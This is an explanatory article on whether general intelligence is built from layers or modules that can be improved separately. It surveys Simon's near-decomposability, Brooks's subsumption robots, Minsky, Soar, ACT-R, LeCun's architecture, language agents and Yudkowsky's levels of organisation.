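# Whether general intelligence is made of layers or modules that can be improved separately

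## What does it mean for intelligence to have parts that can be improved separately?

General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of mental tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists use the term for people, and AI researchers call a machine with comparable range artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, so a program that beats every chess grandmaster but can do nothing else falls far short.

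Theories of general intelligence often divide it into parts, either stacked in layers or working side by side. If these theories are right, someone might be able to improve a mind by improving one part, such as memory, and leaving the rest alone. Whether they could depends on what counts as a part and on how strong a claim "improve separately" is meant to be.

### Basic terms

A cognitive architecture is the fixed structure of a mind or AI system, meaning its parts and how they pass information. It doesn't include what the system has learned, so someone who learns Portuguese gains knowledge but keeps the same architecture. A module is a part that does one kind of work and whose pieces interact more with each other than with other parts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word a stricter sense in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features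 of a module in this sense. The most important is encapsulation, which means that the module cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows. For example, two lines of equal length with differently angled arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The looser sense suits this question better, since a part might use plenty of outside information and still be possible to improve separately.

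A level is a stage of organisation built from the stage below it, just as sentences are made of words and paragraphs are made of sentences.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numerical connections. Training changes those numbers gradually to improve the outputs. The units are usually arranged in rows called network layers, and each layer performs one step of the computation. A network layer is not a level in the sense just given. A language model is a large neural network trained to predict text, which enables it to answer questions, write programs and operate other software. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task.

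### Three ways of dividing intelligence

Intelligence can be divided by function. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, names eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning. It adds two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, that draw on several of the others. The list describes what a system can do and leaves open how it does it, so it does not divide the system into ten modules. Burnell and colleagues expect the faculties to overlap and build on one another.

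Intelligence can also be divided by level. Perception turns light and sound into shapes and words, concepts group those into kinds of things, and reasoning combines concepts into conclusions. Unlike a list of functions, this division implies that each level needs the one below it. Memory has no single place in the order because every level uses it.

Psychologists who build intelligence tests divide intelligence by measured ability. They give many different tests to many people, then use factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together and posit a dimension behind each cluster. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the three strata of the leading scheme, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. A common factor, g, is at the top, followed by broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and processing speed, then dozens of narrow ones. These strata are groupings of scores rather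 than levels. Factor analysis picks up only differences between people, so it can't detect a mechanism that works equally well in everybody. A dimension also need not correspond to any component. For example, cars' scores for engine, brakes and upholstery would probably rise together because expensive cars tend to do well on all three, even though cars have no "quality" component.

Researchers divide intelligence in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues, who start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, list ten components, as do Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind, but they put planning under on-the-spot reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues put it under executive functions. They also split memory into working memory, long-term storage and retrieval, where Burnell and colleagues have one faculty. They count speed as a component, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out, partly because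 it depends on hardware. So improving planning while leaving reasoning alone is a possible project under Burnell and colleagues' scheme, but it hardly makes sense under the other, where planning is part of reasoning.

### Four claims

Discussions of the subject often run four claims together:

- The parts are distinguishable: an observer can tell them apart and say what each does.
- A part can fail while the others go on working.
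- A part is separately improvable: someone can make it better, to the benefit of the whole, while the other parts stay as they are.
- The gains add up: two better parts bring the sum of what each would have brought alone.

A bicycle has parts that are distinguishable but don't fail separately, and parts that fail separately but can't be improved separately. The pedals and chain are easy to tell apart, but when the chain snaps, the pedals no longer drive the wheel. The gears can fail separately, because a rider whose shifter cable breaks is left with one gear but can still pedal, steer and stop. But they can't be improved separately. An eleven-speed cassette (the stack of sprockets on the rear wheel) has its sprockets closer together than an eight-speed one, so fitting it without changing the old chain and shifter makes the bicycle worse, because they won't run properly on it.

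A bicycle's lamp and brakes can be improved separately, but their gains do not simply add. On an unlit road, a prudent rider goes slowly enough to stop within the distance her lamp lights. If the lamp reaches a distance *L* and the brakes slow the bicycle at a steady rate *a*, her maximum safe speed is √(2*aL*), ignoring reaction time. Doubling either the lamp's reach or the braking rate raises that speed by about 41 per cent. Doubling both raises it by 100 per cent, which is more than the sum of the two separate gains.

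The claims also don't form a sequence in which each one implies the next. A part can be improved separately even if it can't fail separately. If a bicycle chain breaks, the pedals can't turn the wheel, but oiling the chain improves it without requiring changes to any other part.

Much of the evidence about human minds concerns abilities that fail separately. A brain injury can leave a person unable to recognize faces or perceive motion while the rest of their thinking stays normal. Such cases are good evidence that the damaged system can fail alone, but weak evidence that anyone could make it better than normal without making other abilities worse.

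Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, proposes that two processes are modules if and only if each can change independently of the other. He reports an experiment by Smulders and colleagues in which people saw a digit that indicated which hand to respond with. Making the digit harder to read added 34 milliseconds to the time before one side of the motor cortex became more active than the other, and about 1 millisecond to the time from then until the keypress. Requiring three keystrokes instead of one added 21 milliseconds to the later interval and about 4 to the earlier. The standard error on each of the two small figures is 8 milliseconds, so each change may also have had a modest effect on the other interval. Reading the digit and launching the response look like separate processes. But both changes made people slower, and it may not be possible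 to improve a process separately even if an experimenter can slow it separately.

### Why complex systems have parts

Herbert Simon, a social scientist and AI pioneer, gave the classic argument for expecting complex systems to have parts in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one run, and if the telephone interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable subassembly, ten subassemblies into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch, which takes 111 assemblies in all.

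Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption each time either watchmaker adds a part. Tempus finishes a 1,000-part watch on a given attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 times in a million, and loses an average of 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption. Hora finishes a ten-part assembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten, and loses about five. Simon multiplies the ratios (1/111 × 20 × 20,000) and concludes that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. This is a rough estimate. Counting every part fitted, lost or kept, gives about 2.3 million per watch for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio nearer two thousand. The difference matters little, since Simon did not want anyone to take the number seriously. His point was that complex things arise far faster when there are stable intermediate forms.

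The parable is about assembly, however, and a watch made from subassemblies is not necessarily easy to improve. Simon's example of a safe fits improvement better. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so someone trying combinations blindly should expect to try about 50 billion billion of them. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the expected number of trials drops to 10 × 50, or 500. The click helps so much because it reveals when one dial is correct regardless of the other nine, whereas without it a person who has set nine dials correctly cannot tell that they have made any progress.

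Parts of real systems are rarely as independent as the dials. Simon calls the usual case near-decomposability, meaning that interactions are strong within parts and weak, but not absent, between them. His example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside, with good but imperfect insulation between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The table shows the rate of heat flow between each pair of four cubicles, two in room A and two in room B, per degree of temperature difference.

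| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| **A2** | 100 | – | 1 | 1 |
| **B1** | 2 | 1 | – | 100 |
| **B2** | 0 | 1 | 100 | – |

The large numbers are in blocks along the diagonal, one block per room. Within hours, the cubicles in each room reach a common temperature, almost regardless of the other room. Over days, the whole building evens out, and by then one thermometer per room is enough to track the changes. Simon's general result is that each component behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

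The time scale in that result matters for improving one part of a mind, because a change that at first seems confined to that part may later affect the rest through weak links. Simon also allowed for exceptions. In an economy, most industries deal mainly with a few others, but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them. A single working memory shared across a mind might be connected to the other parts in the same way. Simon also left open how much of the world is really made of weakly linked parts, and how far people simply fail to notice or understand systems that aren't.

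### Writing the question down

A little notation keeps the claims apart. Let *m*₁ be the quality of one part, *m*₂ the quality of another, and so on up to *m*ₙ. The performance of the whole is then some function F(*m*₁, ..., *m*ₙ). Take two parts, hold any others fixed, and write *m*₁′ and *m*₂′ for their improved versions. The gains from improving each part alone, and from improving both, are:

G₁ = F(*m*₁′, *m*₂) − F(*m*₁, *m*₂)

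G₂ = F(*m*₁, *m*₂′) − F(*m*₁, *m*₂)

G₁₂ = F(*m*₁′, *m*₂′) − F(*m*₁, *m*₂)

If the gain from improving one part doesn't depend on the other, then G₁₂ = G₁ + G₂. This holds for every possible improvement only when F is a sum of separate terms, one for each part. If G₁₂ is greater than G₁ + G₂, the parts are complementary, like the lamp and brakes, and improving one helps more when the other is better too. In the extreme case, one poor part, a weak link, limits the whole however good the others become. G₁₂ can also be less than G₁ + G₂, as with puncture-proof tyres and a repair kit, where having either makes the other nearly useless.

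The cassette is a harder case because G₁ is negative and G₁₂ is positive. Suppose the old bicycle scores 10. Replacing only the cassette lowers the score to 6, as does replacing only the chain and shifter, but replacing all three raises it to 12. A mechanic who changes one thing at a time and keeps only what helps will never get past 10. Sternberg's *Modular processes in mind and brain* (2011) quotes the vision scientist David Marr on this problem. Marr argued in 1976 that without modular design, a small improvement to one part requires "many simultaneous compensating changes elsewhere", which makes the whole very hard to improve, both for a human designer and for natural selection.

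Whether gains add up depends on the scale used to measure them. The gains from the lamp and the brakes don't add in kilometres per hour, but they add exactly on a logarithmic scale, which tracks percentage changes. Writing F(*m*₁, ..., *m*ₙ) also assumes that the parts can be told apart and that each has its own quality to measure. That assumption is already in doubt for AI systems. Burnell and colleagues expect that isolating the core model from its tools and other components will become impractical, so they recommend testing the system as a whole. They accept that the same model will then seem more intelligent inside a better scaffold, much as a person might with a calculator.

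Whether an AI system's parts can be improved separately matters for how fast AI could improve itself. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more. If the parts can be improved separately, and designers can tell when each one has got better, they can work on many parts at once and keep every improvement. *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (Simon, 2002) makes a similar argument about biology: under natural selection, nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster than others. If improving an AI system instead takes several changes that work only together, even a cleverer designer still has to find all of them. Whether a modular mind would on balance speed up or slow down self-improvement is disputed.

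## What layered and modular designs have been proposed?

A design for a mind has to specify what its parts are and what passes between them. Researchers have proposed some designs as plans for machines and others as theories of how people think. How the parts connect largely determines whether one part can be improved on its own.

### Brooks's subsumption architecture

In the mid-1980s, engineers usually divided a robot's control system into a chain of stages: sensing, modelling the surroundings, planning, carrying out the plan and driving the motors. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, pointed out that such a robot cannot run until every stage exists. Improving a stage later is also awkward, because the engineer must either keep its connections to the neighbouring stages unchanged or change those stages too.

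Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, divided the work by behaviour instead. He listed eight levels of competence, numbered 0 to 7. At level 0 the robot avoids touching things, at level 1 it also wanders about, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. Level 3 adds map-making, and at level 7 the robot reasons about how objects behave and changes its plans accordingly. The robot reaches each level through a control layer, a small network of simple processors that send one another messages along wires. These control layers are unrelated to the layers of a neural network. By 1986 Brooks had finished two control layers and built part of a third.

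In the bottom layer, one module turns readings from twelve sonar sensors into a rough map of obstacles, and another stops the robot if something is directly ahead. A third treats each obstacle as repelling the robot with a force that falls off with the square of the distance, and adds up these forces. When the total is large enough, a module called Runaway sends a command to turn. With only this layer, the robot found an open space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doorways.

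The next layer makes the robot wander. A module called Wander picks a new heading about every ten seconds. Another, called Avoid, combines that heading with the total push computed in the bottom layer, so the robot moves roughly in the chosen direction while steering around obstacles. Avoid's command then replaces Runaway's.

The replacement works through suppression. A wire runs from the higher layer to a lower module's input, and a signal on that wire blocks the usual input for a fixed time and takes its place. In a related mechanism, inhibition, the wire runs to a module's output, and a signal blocks that output without replacing it. Because the block expires, the lower layer takes over again whenever the higher one sends nothing, for instance because it hasn't finished its computation.

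A trip across the laboratory used all three layers. After the robot had sat idle for a few seconds, the third layer stopped the wandering, looked for a corridor of free space and sent the Avoid layer headings that led along it. If someone walked in front, Avoid changed the heading so that the robot went around them and continued to its original goal. Sometimes a sonar error put the goal behind a wall. The pull towards the goal and the push away from the wall then roughly cancelled out, and the robot stopped until the third layer detected that it was idle and started a new search.

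Brooks claimed that an engineer can build such a system by debugging the bottom layer, never altering it again, and adding each new layer on top. This claim covers adding parts but not improving existing ones. The Avoid module, for example, reads a force from inside the bottom layer and overrides a command on its way to the motors. An engineer who later wants to improve the bottom layer has to reproduce those internal signals or rewrite the layers above it.

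Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley that reports this problem in practice. Hartley found the architecture "not sufficiently modular". Higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so nobody could design them independently, and even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle meant redesigning the whole controller. Hartley also found that the ranking of behaviours was sometimes artificial, and that a lower one should sometimes take priority over a higher one.

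The most capable subsumption robot, Herbert, was designed to find and fetch soda cans in an office. According to Gat, there is no record of it completing the whole task flawlessly. Two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, also had layers, but their higher layers gave the lower ones inputs or advice instead of overriding their results. Tooth collected styrofoam cups and carried them to a light, and Rocky III did something similar outdoors. They ran dozens of trials without failing. Herbert's task was much more ambitious, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much the change in how the layers interacted helped.

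Around 1990, three groups arrived more or less independently at another design, which has three layers. A controller runs fast feedback loops such as following a wall, a sequencer chooses which loop to run, and a deliberator does slow work such as planning. If the plan takes a robot through a door that turns out to be shut, the loop for passing through doorways should detect its own failure, so that the sequencer can try something else or wait for a new plan. An engineer can improve the loop without changing the deliberator, provided the loop still reports its failures in the same way.

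According to *Cross paradigm analysis of autonomous agent architecture*, designers who avoid central control altogether find it hard to specify which module has priority when several are ready to act. But a system with central control may miss dangers elsewhere when it focuses attention on one thing.

### Minsky's agents and levels

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, described a mind made of much smaller parts in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He called these parts agents, and each does something so simple that it needs no intelligence. To stack toy blocks into a tower, an agent called Builder switches on three others. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add adds a block, and End stops the process when the tower is high enough. Add relies on Find, Get and Put, which rely on agents for seeing, grasping and moving. Builder only switches other agents on and off, so the ability to build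 a tower comes from how the agents are connected.

Minsky thought that some of the most important improvements in a mind are new arrangements of old agents, an idea he named Papert's principle after his colleague Seymour Papert. Young children often think that water poured from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one has become more water. In his explanation, they already have agents that compare heights and widths, and as they get older they gain a manager that selects which of these agents to rely on. If the principle is right, testing each old agent separately would show no improvement in a child who had become much better at the task.

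Minsky's later scheme has six levels of mental activity. *Part V. Levels of Mental Activities* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, illustrates them with one episode. Joan is crossing a street to deliver a report when she hears a sound and turns her head, which is an instinctive reaction. She recognises an oncoming car as a danger, which is a learned reaction. She then deliberates about whether to retreat or cross, and sprints across. Afterwards she thinks over that impulsive decision, which is reflective thinking. Her unease about arriving late is self-reflective, since it requires her to keep track of her own plans. Wondering what her friends would have thought if she had been killed is self-conscious, since she is comparing her conduct with her ideals.

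Rules of the form "if this situation, do that" are enough for many reactions. Deliberation needs rules with a third term, the likely result, so that a person can compare arriving late with risking injury before moving. Chaining these rules produces a plan, but the number of possible chains grows fast. Two options at each of twenty steps give about a million paths. Searching ten steps forward from the start and ten steps back from the goal reduces this to about a thousand in each direction, if the backward search also has only two branches at each step. Minsky thought the harder problem was guessing good intermediate goals, which takes common-sense knowledge. On this view, better knowledge can greatly improve deliberation even if the search procedure stays the same.

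Minsky wrote that each level builds on the previous one, but in his example higher levels also influence lower ones. Joan can't have learned by trial and error that cars are dangerous, because she probably would not have survived. She must have worked it out or heard it from someone, and both involve higher levels, so her learned reactions come partly from her thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky's five levels, which run from program code up to deliberation, form a stricter stack, with each level supplying the material for the next.

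### Soar, ACT-R and the Common Model

Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist who had long worked with Simon, divided cognition into levels by how long their operations take in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). A neuron takes about a millisecond to act, and a small neural circuit takes about ten. The simplest deliberate act takes about a tenth of a second, a simple operation about a second, and a small task, such as a move in speed chess, about ten seconds. Newell called the range from a tenth of a second to ten seconds the cognitive band. A biological band lies below it, and a rational band of minutes to hours and a social band of days to months lie above it. Each level is roughly ten times slower than the one below because its operations combine several from that lower level. This limits theories of the mind, because someone who answers a question in one second has had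 time for only about ten deliberate acts.

Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom built Soar in the 1980s as a single architecture for all kinds of tasks. It keeps the current situation in working memory and long-term knowledge in if-then rules, some for proposing actions and others for choosing between them. Suppose three blocks are on a table and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Soar could move A onto B or B onto C, but has no rule for choosing between these moves. It treats this as an impasse and sets up a subgoal of making the choice. It simulates each move, finds that putting A on B first would get in the way of moving B, and chooses to move B first. It then stores the result as a new rule, so the same impasse doesn't arise again. Soar therefore has no separate planner, and plans by resolving impasses when its rules don't settle what to do.

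Soar originally had one long-term memory, made of rules. In the 2000s Laird's group added separate memories for facts and past episodes, along with reinforcement learning, which adjusts preferences according to reward. They kept the cycle of proposing and choosing actions, and so extended an old architecture without starting again, as Brooks had hoped designers could.

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed as a theory of human thought, has separate modules for vision, hand movements, factual memory and the current goal. Each module communicates through a buffer that holds one item at a time. A central system checks the buffers against a set of if-then rules and applies one rule roughly every 50 milliseconds. If the screen shows "3 + 4", the visual module puts the digits in its buffer and a rule requests their sum from factual memory. Memory returns 7, and another rule has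 the hand module press that key. A researcher can replace the memory module without changing vision, as long as the new one works with the same buffer. But the buffer limits the gain, because even a much larger memory would still deliver one item at a time.

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom described what Soar, ACT-R and a related architecture, Sigma, had in common. They called it a standard model of the mind, and researchers now call it the Common Model of Cognition. Its five components are perception, motor control, working memory, a long-term memory for facts and another for procedures. It has no module for planning or for language, though Fodor had counted language among his modules. Laird and his colleagues hypothesized that both abilities come from many short cycles in which the general components apply learned knowledge to the situation at hand. If they are right, planning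 can be distinguished from other abilities but has no component of its own that could be replaced with a better one. Improving it would require adding knowledge or improving a component that everything else uses too.

### Goertzel's cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, worked with colleagues to combine pieces from several architectures, aiming for a complete design, while the Common Model keeps what different architectures share. Laird and his co-authors drew this contrast, and *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) repeats it.

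In Goertzel's main design, CogPrime, several processes work on one store of knowledge. One makes uncertain inferences, another evolves small programs that fit the data, a third forms new concepts and a fourth allocates attention. Goertzel uses the term "cognitive synergy" to mean that these processes help one another when one gets stuck. Suppose the system must find out why a robot keeps dropping cups, and the inference process has too many explanations to check. The attention process narrows the search to events just before each drop. The program-learning process then finds that the dropped cups were wet, concept formation creates a category of wet objects, and inference resumes with a shorter list of explanations.

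Goertzel concluded that a partial system may show little of the ability that the finished one would have. For example, suppose a problem has ten steps, and the inference process alone gets through each step half the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about once in a thousand attempts. Suppose also that there are helpers that solve nothing by themselves but get the inference process past 80 per cent of the steps it would otherwise fail. With them, it gets through each step with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and solves the whole problem with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Compared with a system that has neither, the gain from adding both (G₁₂) is far larger than the sum of the gains from adding inference alone (G₁) and the helpers alone (G₂).

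An engineer who tested each part alone on whole problems would probably throw all of them away. Measuring success per step works better, since adding the helpers raises it from 50 to 90 per cent, but someone first has to define a step. Ablation, which means disabling one part to see which abilities suffer, would show what the helpers contribute, but only once there is a working system. If Goertzel is right, a partial system's low scores are little help in predicting whether the synergy will ever appear, because a design that will never work also shows little ability when half-built.

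### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed six modules in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Perception estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how that state will change in response to actions. A cost module scores how undesirable a state is. Designers fix one part of this module in advance, and another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other five modules for the current task.

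Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. The configurator sets the cost module to penalise distance between the cup and the shelf. Perception estimates where everything is, the actor proposes a sequence of movements, the world model predicts the outcome and the cost module scores it. The actor revises the sequence to lower the cost, the arm makes the first movement, and the process repeats from the new state. LeCun called this Mode 2. The actor can also learn to go straight from the state to the action that planning would have found. This fast reaction is Mode 1, and Soar's stored rules serve a similar purpose.

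LeCun wanted the modules to be differentiable, so that training can trace a final error back through all of them and calculate how to adjust each one. This allows joint training, though engineers can still train the modules in stages. The modules exchange learned representations, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning depends on how training went. A world model trained on one perception module's representations can't use another's. Replacing the perception module, even with a better one, would therefore usually mean retraining the world model, the critic and the actor.

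Meta tested part of the plan in June 2025 with a system called V-JEPA 2. Its researchers trained a perception network on more than a million hours of video, froze it, and trained a predictor on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories could then pick up and place objects when given pictures of the goal, although neither laboratory had supplied training data. The predictor therefore made the perception network useful for robotics without changing it. But the researchers supplied the goals. In the full design the configurator would set them, and LeCun had left open how it could learn to do so. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop world models.

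### Language agents

Other researchers put language models inside the older architectures. Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao, Karthik Narasimhan and Thomas Griffiths described how in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA, 2023). A CoALA agent has a working memory and, like later versions of Soar, three long-term memories, for past events, facts and procedures. The procedures are partly in the scaffold's code and partly in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

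Suppose the agent has to repair a program. It reads the bug report into working memory and retrieves notes on a similar bug from its memory of past events. The model proposes several changes, evaluates them and selects one. The scaffold makes the change, runs the program's tests and puts the results into working memory. The cycle repeats until all the tests pass, and the agent can then store what it learned for next time.

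A developer can give such an agent a better search tool or a larger store of notes without retraining the model. Sumers and his co-authors considered it riskier for an agent to rewrite its own procedures than to store facts, because a bad rewrite can introduce bugs or undermine what the designers intended.

CoALA is a framework for describing and planning agents, so there is no single CoALA program to test. By 2025 and 2026, however, commercial coding agents had the same general form, with a language model working in a loop and using tools and notes in files. Cognitive scientists have also compared these agents with the older architectures. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) describes how Wray, Kirk and Laird catalogued design patterns that recur in both and used the catalogue to diagnose what current agents lack. The model and the scaffold are not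 entirely separate, because developers now train models to use tools, sometimes those of a particular scaffold.

### Proposals to separate reasoning, purpose and knowledge

Inside a language agent, one set of weights still does the reasoning, stores most of the knowledge and carries whatever aims training has instilled. In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) argue that this mixture is why AI systems struggle to recombine familiar pieces in new ways. Their proposed architecture, ReSynth, has three modules. The Intellect reasons, the Identity supplies purpose and directs attention, and Memory records which rules the Intellect found and which operations it used. Each module has its own internal workings, and in principle a designer could change the Identity without altering stored knowledge, or add to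 Memory without harming the reasoning.

The Intellect has two operations. Decomposition takes an observation and a scope set by the Identity, and returns the constraints that govern the observation within that scope. Recomposition takes constraints and returns every arrangement that satisfies them, including ones the system has never encountered. Suppose the Identity sets grammar as the scope and directs the Intellect to "John loves Mary". Decomposition might find that the sentence consists of a name, a verb and another name. Recomposition would then also produce "Mary loves John". The paper's central proposition is that if each operation can always work on the other's output, the Intellect can generate every variant the constraints permit.

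This is true almost by definition, and the difficult part is decomposition. If decomposition had instead returned the constraint that John always comes first, recomposition would never produce "Mary loves John". The argument depends on a method that reliably finds the right constraints, and Eponon and colleagues leave the full specification of that method to a later paper.

Eponon and colleagues also argue that the older architectures did not separate their components enough. ACT-R's rules are specific to particular domains and its goal buffer belongs to the system that does the reasoning, while Soar generates its own goals when it reaches an impasse. But their evidence for complete separation is indirect. Some of it concerns modular networks that forget less when they learn new tasks. They also cite Semantic Tube Prediction, a training method that they say made language models 16 times more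 data-efficient, but this method constrains the internal states of a single network without dividing it into modules. They further cite neural models' persistent difficulty with the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, but this is out of date for the first version of the test. The ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), in "Claude Opus 5", reported a verified score of 97.5 per cent on that version. Eponon and colleagues themselves call it an empirical bet that future problems will require the kind of recombination they have in mind.

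Subasioglu and Subasioglu propose five "pillars": senses fused through a body, core directives, knowledge structures that can be revised as the system learns, many interconnected expert modules, and a layer that coordinates them. They disagree with ReSynth about how separate purpose and knowledge can be. In their account, a system's directives shape how it organises what it learns, so two systems with the same experience but different directives organise their knowledge differently. If so, replacing the directives would leave the system with knowledge organised for the old ones. ReSynth partly shares this problem, because its Identity also directs what the Intellect attends to and therefore what ends up in Memory. Swapping the Identity could leave every record intact but poorly suited to the new purpose.

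de los Riscos and colleagues offer a mathematical language for comparing architectures. They separate the workflow, meaning which modules exist and what may feed into what, from the knowledge and methods inside each module. On a car assembly line, a worker or a robot can tighten the wheel bolts, and the order of operations stays the same. This describes precisely what it means to replace one part, though it doesn't guarantee that a replacement will help the whole. The two sides are also coupled, since the connections between modules must suit the kind of knowledge that passes through them.

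None of these three proposals includes a test at scale. Eponon and colleagues generated no data. Subasioglu and Subasioglu applied their criteria to four existing systems but built none of their own. De los Riscos and colleagues only sketch a simple learning agent.

### The designs compared

| Design | Parts | Stacked or side by side | Built separately or trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsumption | Control layers for avoiding, wandering, exploring and so on | Stacked | Built one at a time, from the bottom up |
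| Three-layer robots | Controller, sequencer, deliberator | Stacked | Built separately |
| *The Society of Mind* | Many simple agents and their managers | Side by side, in nested groups | A theory of human minds, in which new managers develop over time |
| *The Emotion Machine* | Six levels, from instinctive to self-conscious | Stacked | A theory of human minds, in which higher levels also shape lower ones |
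| Soar | Working memory, rules, and later memories for facts and episodes | Side by side | Built separately, with new rules learned in use |
| ACT-R | Vision, hands, factual memory, goals, central rules | Side by side | Built separately, joined by buffers |
| Common Model | Perception, motor control, working memory, two long-term memories | Side by side | A summary of existing architectures |
| CogPrime | Inference, program learning, concept formation, attention | Side by side, around shared knowledge | Built separately, but meant to work only in combination |
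| LeCun's architecture | Configurator, perception, world model, cost, actor, memory | Side by side | Suited to joint training; V-JEPA 2 trained two parts in stages |
| CoALA | Language model, working memory, three long-term memories, tools | Side by side | The model trained as a whole, the scaffold built separately |
| ReSynth | Intellect, Identity, Memory | Side by side, with the Identity directing | Separate by design, not yet built |
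| True Intelligence | Five pillars, including directives and a coordinating layer | Side by side, under a coordinating layer | Not yet built |

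## Do the higher levels of thinking depend on the lower ones?

Brooks's robots, Minsky's six levels and Newell's bands all place some kinds of activity on top of others. If the upper ones need the lower ones, improving reasoning may require improving perception first. Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a draft that appeared as a book chapter in 2007, gives the fullest argument for this dependence. He was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and he wanted to work out what the designer of a general AI would have to build.

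### The five levels

The lowest of his levels is code, meaning a program's instructions and data structures. The human counterpart is neurons and their circuits.

The next level consists of sensory modalities such as vision, which process input in stages. Early stages detect simple features such as edges, and later ones combine them into surfaces and objects. Yudkowsky thinks the same machinery runs in reverse to produce mental images. Modalities characteristically recognise the same thing under different conditions. Someone who tilts a chess pawn still sees the same pawn, although the light from it now falls on different cells in the eye. An AI would not need human senses, and Yudkowsky suggested starting with a modality for simulated billiard balls, a Go board or program code.

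Concepts are patterns that a mind abstracts from experience and stores for reuse. A person with the concept "red" can pick out red things and imagine a lemon as red. Imagining the red lemon is harder to explain, because painting every point of it the same shade would remove the shading and texture that make it look like a lemon.

A thought combines concepts into a one-off structure that builds or changes a mental image, the typical example being a sentence. Deliberation is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something. In this scheme, modalities come from evolution or a programmer, concepts come from experience, and the mind invents thoughts as it goes along.

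Yudkowsky illustrates the levels by asking readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He pictured a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. In his reconstruction, both concepts came from earlier visual experience, and the thought applied "triangular" to "light bulb". This first required picking out shape as the relevant feature of triangles, rather than, say, the thickness of their lines. A flat triangle doesn't fit a solid bulb, so the triangle became a pyramid. Sharp glass cuts people, so the edges became smooth. He estimated that this took less than a second, which allows fewer than 200 steps in a row by his figure of 200 firings a second for a neuron. Deliberation would begin if he then asked how a factory could make such a bulb.

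He offered this as an illustration rather than evidence, because people can observe very little of how they form an image. But it makes his complaint about AI easy to understand. A program that stores "light bulb" only as a label has no representation of a shape it could change or of glass that could be sharp.

### The argument from AI's early failures

Yudkowsky argues that AI researchers tried to program the upper levels directly and left out the levels underneath. He compares them to a team that wants a machine to do addition but doesn't know how a processor adds. The team writes an "expert system", a program full of stored facts such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 21 + 16 = 37. To cover every pair of 32-bit numbers, it needs 2³² × 2³² entries, or about 18 billion billion.

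A processor instead adds the numbers bit by bit. In each of the 32 columns, it adds two bits and a carry, which gives only 2³ = 8 possible cases, so eight rules replace the entire table.

Yudkowsky thought that much of the common-sense knowledge programmers typed into AI systems resembled entries in that table. For example, if two cars are driving from A to B and the first overtakes the second, the first is now farther from A. People don't need to store this as a fact, because they can picture the road and see that it is true.

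Many of these systems kept their knowledge in semantic networks, which are labels joined by relations such as "is a kind of". This raises the question of how the labels come to mean anything, which Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Yudkowsky claims that if someone replaced every label in a semantic network with a random name, nobody could deduce whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair".

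That may be true of a small network of hand-written facts, but not of a large body of text. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) matched words across pairs of languages without a dictionary or translated text, using only the patterns of word use in each language. Someone who knew English could probably decode much of English with its words renamed in the same way. Harnad's version is harder to answer, because his learner has no first language to match the new one against.

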